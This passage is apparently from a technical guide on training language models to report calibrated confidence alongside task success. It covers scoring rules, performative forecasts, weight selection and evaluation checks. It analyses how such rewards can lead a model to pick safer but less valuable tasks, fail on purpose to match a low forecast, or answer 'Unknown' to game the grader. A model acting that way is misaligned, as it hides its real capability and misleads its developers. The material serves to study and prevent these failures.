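In the two-project example, the agent chooses its work and then reports on it. An agent can also make a forecast first and then influence the outcome. *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009) studies experts who can do this. *Predicting Own Action* (Oka, Todo and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a worker who delays a project so that it finishes when she predicted.

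Shi and colleagues call a mechanism principal-aligned if it never rewards actions that harm the principal, the person who asked for the forecast. They characterize all proper scoring rules with this property. For a single project that either succeeds or fails, the requirement is that success earns at least as much as failure at every stated confidence q. The difference between the two rewards is v − k + 2kq, which is never negative if k is no larger than v. Project A therefore meets this requirement at k = 1. For project B the difference is 2q − 0.5, so an agent that has stated less than 25% confidence earns more by letting the project fail.

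This model fits AI training well in one respect, because the expert's whole payoff comes from the principal, just as an AI system's whole reward comes from the developer's program. The paper also shows that with n experts, a principal-aligned mechanism can cost the principal on the order of n times as much in the worst case. That expense would deter an employer, but it matters less in training, where the reward is only a number.

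An early forecast also changes how much effort is worthwhile. Suppose careful work raises the chance of success from 20% to 80% on a task with a reward of 1, but incurs a deduction of 0.3, perhaps through a penalty on long outputs. On task reward alone, careful work gains 0.6, more than the deduction. At k = 1, an agent that has stated 80% gains 0.96 from careful work, but one that has stated 20% gains only 0.24, less than the deduction. The second agent therefore scores higher by being careless, which makes its 20% forecast accurate.

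An agent that chose its forecast and its effort together would avoid this trap, because stating 80% and working carefully earns 0.34 on average, compared with 0.04 for the careless alternative. Training in small steps might not reach that strategy, because a model that fails most tasks early on and learns to predict failure before it starts loses much of its incentive to try harder.

Oka and colleagues analyze the case where the forecaster also benefits from the task herself. A worker states how likely she is to take a photograph by day or by night, sees the next day's weather, and then decides. Her payoff is her own benefit plus a score for the forecast. They prove that the scoring rule must be strictly proper to guarantee that her best forecast matches how she will act on average.

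When a person is scored on forecasting her own actions, the forecast may be accurate because she has changed her plans. In one paper's example, the weather has a 70% chance of being sunny, 20% cloudy and 10% rainy. She benefits most from working by day when it is sunny and by night when it rains, and has no preference when it is cloudy. If the maximum score for her forecast is 5, she works by night only in rain, and her benefit averages 8.8. If the maximum is 10, she forecasts daytime with certainty and works by day whatever the weather, and her benefit averages 8.0. She switches at a maximum of about 8.5. In the paper's simulations with randomly generated tasks, larger scores also led agents to plan on fewer different actions.

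### Forecasts that change events by themselves

A forecast can also change an event because other people react to it. The standard theory of scoring rules assumes that this does not happen. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) cites a 1956 paper by McCarthy that states this assumption explicitly. Forecasts that violate it are called performative predictions.

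*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a newspaper's AI system that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers who see a high probability withdraw their money, which makes a run more likely. A forecast is honest in this setting if it equals the probability that results from publishing it. The paper calls such a forecast a fixed point.

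Suppose that publishing a forecast of 70% leads to a 70% chance of a run, and that each additional percentage point in the forecast raises the real chance by 0.3 points. The honest forecast of 70% has an average Brier penalty of 0.210. Publishing 85% instead raises the real chance to 74.5% and lowers the average penalty to 0.201, so the system gets a better score for a false forecast that also makes a run more likely.

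This happens because the squared penalty for a slight exaggeration is very small, while the exaggeration moves the event towards certainty at a steady rate. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, if the influence of forecasts on events varies smoothly and randomly, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest, leaving aside forecasts of exactly 0% or 100%. In their simulations of events with five possible outcomes and a randomly chosen linear influence, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.10. Because the influences were chosen at random, this result is weak evidence of how strongly real forecasts move events.

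Changing the scoring rule helps only in simple cases. If there are two outcomes and the forecast's influence has a known limit, a suitable proper rule can make the error as small as the developer likes. But such a rule weights accuracy exponentially more at some probabilities than at others, so a model trained with it might predict badly where accuracy has little weight. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) constructs a class of rules that avoids the incentive to manipulate, in a setting that includes audits.

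These results describe a forecaster that takes its own influence into account. Whether training produces such a forecaster depends on how the program scores forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, training methods lead to honest forecasts if they hold the probability of each outcome fixed while improving the forecast. This suggests that GRPO rewards influence when each forecast leads to its own outcome. If a model instead makes eight forecasts of one event and the program scores them all against the same outcome, no forecast gets credit for having changed it.

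An agent that makes eight attempts at a task is in the second situation. Each attempt needs its own outcome for the task reward, and the calibration reward uses those same outcomes.

### Evidence from workers and agents

Economists have studied a related problem in employment. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) seeks to explain why employers pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output and their workers respond strongly to incentives. In its model, a worker divides effort between several tasks. Paying more for one task can draw effort away from the others, which is especially harmful when the employer can't measure those well.

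A model with a limited number of parameters or a limited token budget could face a similar choice between solving a task and assessing its chances of success. In the two-project example, however, the agent leaves A because the Brier score also depends on how predictable the project is. The developer measures both parts of the reward perfectly, and the agent doesn't need to neglect A to judge it accurately. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that the standard economic account relies on workers who dislike risk. In this example, the reward itself makes an agent avoid risk when it would otherwise be indifferent to it.

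Their model applies more directly when the grader doesn't measure part of a task's value. If a program counts A and B as equal successes, B already scores higher than A without any calibration reward, at 0.95 to 0.60. Adding a calibration reward at k = 1 widens the gap to 0.90 against 0.36.

No published experiment seems to have trained an AI agent on both its task and forecasts of its own success while letting it choose between tasks of different value, so we don't know how often an agent would abandon a more valuable task for a safer one. The closest evidence is Damani and colleagues' test of the Brier reward alone, in which the model learned to fail predictably because it wasn't rewarded for success. A preference for safer tasks could be easier to learn than deliberate failure, because a model would already choose such tasks some of the time, but the difference in reward would often be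 smaller.

*Predicting your own effort*, by Bacon, Chen and colleagues, considers a worker who predicts when a task will be finished and can finish it sooner by working harder. It derives a family of scoring rules for the worker and the manager. This work and that of Oka and colleagues are both theoretical, though Oka and colleagues also tested their ideas on simulated agents. Neither measures the rate at which real people sacrifice output for a better forecasting score.

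### Outside events

When a model forecasts an event it can't affect, such as an election or a court ruling, calibration is part of the task. The model can't choose an easier event or deliberately prevent the one it was given, so it can improve its expected score only by forecasting better. The Brier score can then be the whole reward, without the danger it poses in question answering.

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model this way on yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. They began with 10,000 questions and relevant news headlines from before each forecast date, and later added about 100,000 automatically generated questions. The model saw the questions in chronological order, and only once each because repeated exposure taught it the outcomes. The table gives results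 on 1,265 later questions. ReMax is a reinforcement learning algorithm that subtracts a baseline from each reward without dividing by the standard deviation.

| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

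Training improved both the Brier score and ECE, which is consistent with there being no trade-off between them here. The two measures still ranked the methods differently, since GRPO without the division had the lower ECE and ReMax had the slightly better Brier score. The trained models beat o1, then a leading reasoning model, by only about 0.01 on the Brier score, and the difference was not statistically significant for GRPO without the division. Market prices were far more accurate than any of the models.

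The experiment also supports Bereket and Leskovec's finding about standard GRPO. With division by the standard deviation, 39.3% of forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the probability scale, many at exactly 0 or 1. Without it, the share was 7.9%, but some outputs contained gibberish or switched between languages.

All of these questions concerned past events, so the model couldn't have influenced them. *FutureWorld* (2026) trains agents on events that are still unresolved, again with the Brier score as the reward. The agents can search for information, and the program scores their forecasts after the event. The reward formula uses the same outcome for every forecast of an event, so even if one forecast had influenced the event, training wouldn't credit it over the others for doing so. An agent that could also trade or publish articles, and whose forecasts were scored against separate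 outcomes, would be closer to the two-project case.

A forecast can also start to influence its own outcome after training. *Foresight Learning for SEC Risk Prediction* (2026) trains a model with the Brier score to predict whether risks to companies will materialize. If lenders acted on such predictions, a warning could contribute to the trouble it describes. The model would not have learned to exploit this influence, because it was trained on past outcomes that its forecasts could not change, but its forecasts could still be wrong once people responded to them.

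### Removing the reward for predictability

The most direct remedy is to have a separate system make the forecasts. The agent receives only the task reward and chooses project A, while a second model receives only the calibration reward. This loses some of the advantages of self-assessment, since Damani and colleagues' separate classifiers did worse than RLCR on unfamiliar questions after training on HotpotQA.

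Separation also fails if the forecasts determine which project goes ahead. Boeken and colleagues give an example with two options that succeed 50% and 25% of the time, and a decision maker who picks the one with the higher forecast. Honest forecasts lead to the first option and an average Brier penalty of 0.25. If the forecaster claims that the first option has only a 20% chance, the decision maker picks the second, and the average penalty falls to about 0.19. The false forecast is never scored because nobody tries the first option.

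Masking is a weaker form of separation that applies the calibration reward only to the tokens that state the agent's confidence. If the agent states its confidence after finishing the work, masking should remove the direct incentive to choose a predictable project. If the agent states its confidence first, it reads that number while working, so training could still favour numbers that lead it to produce predictable outcomes. A developer could avoid this by asking for the forecast in a separate copy of the conversation that the working agent never sees.

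Another remedy is to set the task before asking for the forecast. The agent then can't swap A for B, but it may still be able to choose its method. If a quick patch and a lasting repair both count as successes but differ in value, the two-project problem arises again within that task. Multiplying the joint reward by the task's value prevents a low forecast from leading the agent to fail deliberately, but the agent would still prefer B. At k = 1, A would earn 0.36 and B about 0.45.

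Boeken and colleagues also propose a score that removes the p(1 − p) term. It requires several attempts at the same project with one forecast for all of them. If n attempts have a success rate of s and the forecast is q, the penalty is

(s − q)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1).

The second term corrects for chance variation in the success rate. If an agent forecasts 60% for project A and succeeds five times out of eight, the penalty is 0.0006 − 0.0335 ≈ −0.033. A single penalty can be negative, but an honest forecast has an average penalty of zero for any project, so the agent would choose A at every weight. However, the score compares one forecast with an average, so it doesn't reward the agent for distinguishing its better attempts from its worse ones.

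Competition between forecasters can have a similar effect. In *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), the forecasters' rewards add up to zero, so a more predictable outcome can't benefit all of them. With two forecasters, each one's reward could be its own score minus the other's. An agent that both forecasts and does the task could still gain from actions its rival doesn't foresee, so the rival would need to see what the agent is doing.

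If none of these changes is practical, the developer can limit the calibration weight according to how much the actions differ in expected task value. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer ask which rewards lead an expert to recommend the best action and forecast its outcome honestly. One such reward equals the decision maker's gain, but Boeken and colleagues point out that many inaccurate forecasts would then earn just as much as an accurate one. They fix this by adding a small proper score. If the score lies between 0 and 1, and any two actions differ in expected value by more than Δ, giving the score a weight of Δ never changes which action is best. In the two-project example, any weight below 0.125 meets this condition.

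Their proof concerns a forecaster who advises someone else, but the reasoning also applies to an agent that acts for itself, since an honest forecast gets the best average score whichever project the agent chooses. For the Brier score, the limit on the weight k can also be four times higher. An honest forecast has an average penalty between 0 and 0.25, so the average calibration reward can't differ between projects by more than k/4. A weight below 0.5 is therefore too small to outweigh a gap of 0.125, whatever the chances of success.

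In a large collection of tasks, some pairs of options will be almost equal in value, so no useful weight will preserve every choice. By the same calculation, however, an honest agent that maximizes the joint reward gives up at most k/4 of expected task reward in any one choice, which is 0.25 at k = 1 and 0.025 at k = 0.1. A smaller weight reduces this loss but gives the agent less reason to be honest, as it does in question answering.

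## Choosing the weight and checking the trained model

For plain question answering, the highest safe calibration weight is k = 1, but a lower weight may work better. A developer has to train several models at different weights and compare them to find out.

### Baselines

The first model to train has a calibration weight of zero. It should have the same data, compute and prompt as the others, including the request for a confidence. Otherwise the comparison mixes the effect of the reward with the effect of the prompt. Damani and colleagues trained their two models with different prompts, and in Ma and colleagues' experiments the request for a confidence alone lowered accuracy by 3 points.

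Matching compute is harder than matching training steps, because answers with a written analysis are longer and each step takes more compute. Extra training can also improve results regardless of the reward. Arora and colleagues tested their GracefulRL model after 200, 400 and 800 steps and found a higher success rate at the same error rate each time. A developer should therefore compare models at equal steps and again at equal compute.

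The second baseline is the weight-zero model with a separate confidence classifier, which doesn't reduce accuracy. If a joint reward doesn't produce better confidence estimates than this baseline, the only reason to accept lower accuracy is to avoid running a second model. Damani and colleagues' classifiers beat RLCR on mathematics but did worse than it on unfamiliar questions after training on HotpotQA, so this comparison needs data similar to what the model will be used on.

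### Sweeping the weight

A reasonable first sweep is k = 0, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Damani and colleagues compared weights of 0 and 1, and Tan and colleagues also tested 2, so their results provide little evidence about the values in between.

Evenly spaced weights may not give evenly spaced results. Nearly all the change could happen between 0 and 0.1, for example. *SURF* (2026) adjusts the weights to spread the results evenly along the trade-off. It also describes Optimistic Linear Support, an older method that chooses weights adaptively through repeated training runs. A developer with a small budget can do something similar by hand by training at 0, 0.5 and 1, then putting the next weight between the two neighboring models that differ most. A run at k = 2 is also useful for testing whether the checks below detect deliberate failure, though the resulting model isn't a candidate.

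For each run, the developer should plot accuracy against the Brier score at several training steps, because one can worsen while the other improves. Arora and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter RLCR model whose accuracy on AIME peaked around step 400 and then fell, while its Brier score generally kept improving. They kept the version from step 800, which had the highest average reward on the easier MATH-500 problems. A separate validation set of hard problems could have revealed the decline before they chose a version.

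When a model is right less than half the time, its Brier score can improve just because its accuracy falls, which makes its outcomes easier to predict. Always forecasting the model's average accuracy, ā, gives a Brier score of 0.16 at 20% accuracy and about 0.13 at 15%, though this forecast can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Drawing this constant-forecast score, ā(1 − ā), on the same plot as the model's Brier score separates this effect from a real gain.

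### Choosing by a fixed sum

The simplest rule is to fix k and keep the model with the highest value of accuracy minus k times the Brier score. This rule can never select some models that a developer might prefer. Suppose training could produce these three:

| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Total at k = 0.2 | Total at k = 0.4 | Total at k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 64.0% | 0.24 | 0.592 | 0.544 | 0.496 |
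| B | 62.5% | 0.21 | 0.583 | 0.541 | 0.499 |
| C | 60.0% | 0.14 | 0.572 | 0.544 | 0.516 |

No model beats B on both measures, but at every weight either A or C has a higher total. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) explains this geometrically. The best attainable combinations of the two measures form a frontier, and maximizing a weighted sum is equivalent to moving a straight line outward until it last touches that frontier. If the frontier has a dent, the line last touches it at points on either side, never inside the dent.

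A developer who already has model B can choose it, but training on a weighted sum would favor A or C. Even then, randomly sending 62.5% of questions to A and the rest to C would match B's accuracy with a Brier score of 0.2025, slightly better than B's. The dent therefore matters mainly when running two models is impractical and one network can't learn to imitate the mixture. No published sweep seems fine enough to show whether the frontier between accuracy and the Brier score has such dents.

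Chebyshev scalarization can reach them. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) defines this method as minimizing the largest weighted distance from an ideal point. Here the ideal point would be 64% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.14. If accuracy counts three times as much as the Brier score, the largest weighted distances are 0.10 for A, 0.07 for B and 0.12 for C, so the method selects B.

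*GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for learning with several objectives, found that a smoothed version of this method was the most robust on frontiers with large dents. In reinforcement learning, the ideal point isn't known in advance, so the experimenters had to estimate it during training. Other nonlinear formulas have a weaker record. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives theoretical arguments for several of them but also reports failures in practice.

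Using Chebyshev scalarization as a training reward is risky for calibration because, at any moment, it improves only the objective with the largest weighted distance. When that is the Brier score, the model trains on calibration alone and can increase its reward by failing on purpose. Methods that change the weights during training carry the same risk if the effective k rises above 1. It is safer to use the Chebyshev rule only to choose among finished models, or to apply the calibration reward only to the confidence tokens.

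### Holding accuracy above a floor

A developer may know how much accuracy the product can lose but not which weight would keep the loss within that limit. Constrained training adjusts the weight automatically. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) writes out the general method, which adds each constrained objective to the reward after multiplying it by a number that changes during training. Here the reward would be

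λc − (q − c)²,

where the multiplier λ is the payment for a right answer. This is equivalent to a calibration weight of k = 1/λ. After each update, the program sets

λ ← max(1, λ + η(floor − accuracy)),

where η is a step size. If the floor is 62%, recent accuracy is 60% and η is 5, λ rises from 2 to 2.1 and k falls from 0.50 to 0.48. Once accuracy is above the floor, λ falls and calibration gets more weight.

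The usual method only stops λ from going below zero, but here λ must be at least 1 to keep k within the safe range.

*Position* (2025) compares adjustable multipliers with fixed penalties on a linear classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. The adjustable multiplier hit the target for 15 of 20 step sizes. Only one of 20 fixed penalties avoided a collapsed solution, and it overshot to 75%. A linear classifier is much easier to train than a language model, so this result is better evidence for the principle than for how well the method would work with RLCR.

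The method has also worked on a language model, though it was used to train harmlessness instead of confidence. In *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025), the multiplier rose while the model's harm score was over the limit and fell once it was under. This phase took 20 training steps because it began from a model trained with a fixed multiplier of 2. A looser limit made the model more helpful and less harmless. The developer still has to choose a trade-off, but can express it as a limit on harm or, when training for calibration, on lost accuracy. Such a limit is easier to justify than a weight.

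Noise is a bigger problem with an accuracy floor. Arora and colleagues used 32 problems per update, and accuracy measured on a batch that small can be off by several points depending on which problems it contains. The program should average accuracy over many updates or measure it on a fixed validation set. The floor also has to be attainable. If it is higher than correctness-only training can reach, λ keeps rising and the calibration reward has less and less effect. A model can also meet a floor on average accuracy by improving on easy questions while getting worse on hard ones, so hard questions may need their own floor.

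### Choosing by the cost of errors

If a right answer is worth 1, an error costs e and declining costs nothing, the average value of a model is its success rate minus e times its error rate. Arora and colleagues' AIME results give a worked example. Moving from the boldest instruction to the most cautious one lowered the success rate by 3.1 points and the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%, or 70.2 points. The cautious setting is better when

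70.2e > 3.1, or e > 0.044.

The cautious setting is therefore worth using once the harm from an error exceeds about 4.4% of the value of a success. It solves at most 17.8% of the problems and gets 8.9% wrong, so never answering is better once that harm exceeds about twice the value of a success.

Declining usually has a drawback, since somebody may have to solve the problem another way. The cautious setting declines 73.3 percentage points more often. If each additional declined problem carries a penalty of 0.1, the break-even penalty for an error rises from 0.044 to about 0.15.

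The 3.1 points also exclude any accuracy lost in training. Suppose a model trained only for correctness solved another 5% of the problems and made that many fewer errors. The cautious setting would then give up 8.1 points of success to avoid 65.2 points of error, and it would break even if an error did about 0.12 times as much harm as a success did good. That would probably not change the decision for most uses.

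A user can apply the same calculation to choose between models that state a confidence. If accepting a right answer gains 1 and accepting a wrong one loses e, the user should accept answers with confidence above e/(1 + e), which is 50% when e = 1. The two calibrated models from the opening section are both right 62% of the time. With e = 1, the user accepts every answer from the model that always states 62% and gets 0.62 − 0.38 = 0.24 per question. The other model states 90% on half the questions and 34% on the rest, so the user accepts only the 90% answers and gets 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40 per question. A model with uninformative confidence would need 70% accuracy to match that.

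If the user loses only 0.1 from an error, they accept every answer from both models, and better confidence estimates don't help them. The developer should then choose the most accurate model. When users lose different amounts from an error, the developer can calculate each model's value at several of these amounts and look for a weight that does well across the range.

### What to report

Average accuracy can hide deliberate failure, so a report should give accuracy by difficulty, using groups that the developer fixes before comparing models. Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B at an unsafe weight, k = 2, on HotpotQA questions with two paragraphs removed at random. Accuracy was 53.0% on easy questions and 9.6% on hard ones, compared with 62.7% and 21.0% after correctness-only training. On Big-Math, the same weight lowered accuracy by less than half a point at every difficulty, so a good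 result on one dataset doesn't show that a reward is safe.

An evaluation should report the share of questions attempted alongside accuracy. A model can hack the reward by answering "Unknown" with zero confidence, and a grader that only marks this wrong doesn't distinguish a failed attempt from giving up. The evaluation should also count empty and malformed answers separately, because they usually indicate a formatting fault.

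To assess confidence, the report should give the model's Brier score alongside that of a constant forecast, and its AUROC alongside its accuracy. When Yu and colleagues trained Llama on their calibration reward alone, its AUROC was sometimes 0.84 or higher, even though it got almost every answer wrong. Tan and colleagues also report accuracy minus average confidence, which is negative when a model is overconfident and positive when it is underconfident. ECE doesn't distinguish between the two.

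A histogram of stated confidence shows how much of the scale the model uses. On HotpotQA, Damani and colleagues found that the model trained only for correctness gave nearly all its answers a confidence between 0.9 and 1.0, while the RLCR model gave many a confidence between 0.4 and 0.8. In another check, which needs no answer key, they sampled several answers to a question, averaged the confidence for each distinct answer, and added up the averages. If only one answer can be right, the total should not exceed 1. RLCR's totals clustered around 1 on HotpotQA but went above 1 on unfamiliar datasets.

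The report should give results for each unfamiliar dataset separately, because overconfidence on one can cancel underconfidence on another in an average. It should also give answer length. On the six datasets that the HotpotQA models were not trained on, the RLCR model averaged 300 tokens per answer and the correctness-only model averaged 142.

### How many questions the test needs

Both models should answer the same questions. Questions that both get right, or both get wrong, don't help to tell the models apart, so the noise comes only from the share d on which exactly one is right. To detect a true difference of δ with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level, the test needs about

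n = 7.85d/δ²

questions. The factor is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. With d = 10% and a loss of one point, n is about 7,800. The table gives the number of questions for other cases.

| Loss to detect | Models differ on 5% of questions | On 10% | On 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 15,700 | 31,400 | 62,800 |
| 1 point | 3,900 | 7,800 | 15,700 |
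| 2 points | 980 | 2,000 | 3,900 |
| 5 points | 160 | 310 | 630 |

A developer can estimate d from a few hundred questions before running the full test. If the models answered separate sets of questions instead, detecting a one-point loss at about 63% accuracy would take roughly 37,000 questions per model.

Published tests are much smaller. At d = 10%, the smallest loss that Damani and colleagues could reliably detect is about 2.8 points with their 1,000 HotpotQA questions and about 4 points with MATH-500. Their six unfamiliar datasets contain 9,813 questions in total, which would be enough to detect a one-point loss, but 44% of those questions come from SimpleQA.

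If the developer can tolerate losing one point of accuracy, the upper end of the 95% interval for the loss has to be below one point. A loss that isn't statistically significant could still be larger than that. Adding test questions doesn't remove the variation between training runs. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.5 points across runs of the same method, the difference between single runs of two methods has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. Averaging three runs of each method reduces it to about 0.4.

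### Diagnosing a bad result

Several faults produce the same drop in average accuracy, but they differ in the other measures and in the outputs themselves.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy falls most on hard questions, and more answers decline with 0% confidence | The calibration weight is above the safe limit, perhaps because of the reward's scale or partial credit | Convert the reward so that a right answer earns 1 more than a wrong one, then set k to 1 or less |
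| Accuracy, ECE and Brier score are all near zero | Calibration is the whole reward | Restore the correctness reward, or apply the calibration reward only to the confidence tokens |
| Accuracy peaks and then falls while the Brier score improves | Later training trades accuracy for calibration | Keep an earlier version, and choose it by accuracy as well as reward |
| Accuracy falls at every difficulty, with few declined answers | The prompt, grading errors or very large penalties for confident mistakes | Compare with k = 0 under the same prompt, check the grader, and use a reward with bounded penalties |
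| The reasoning reaches the right answer but the final answer is wrong | A formatting habit from narrow training data | Clarify the prompt, and train on more varied questions |
| Nearly every confidence is close to 100% | The calibration weight is too small, or the algorithm divides by the standard deviation | Raise k within the safe range, and remove the division |
| ECE is low but AUROC is near 0.5 | The model states its average accuracy on everything | Ask for a written analysis before the confidence, or add a classifier |
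| The model states only a few confidence values | It rarely used the rest of the scale before training | Train first on examples that cover the whole scale |
| Calibration is good on familiar questions and poor elsewhere | The training data are too narrow | Add other subjects, and recalibrate on data from the intended use |
| The accuracy multiplier keeps rising | The floor is above what the model can reach | Lower the floor, or improve the correctness-only baseline |
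| The model declines every question or always uses the fallback | The reward for abstaining exceeds the early success rate | Lower that reward at first, or use GracefulRL with larger groups |
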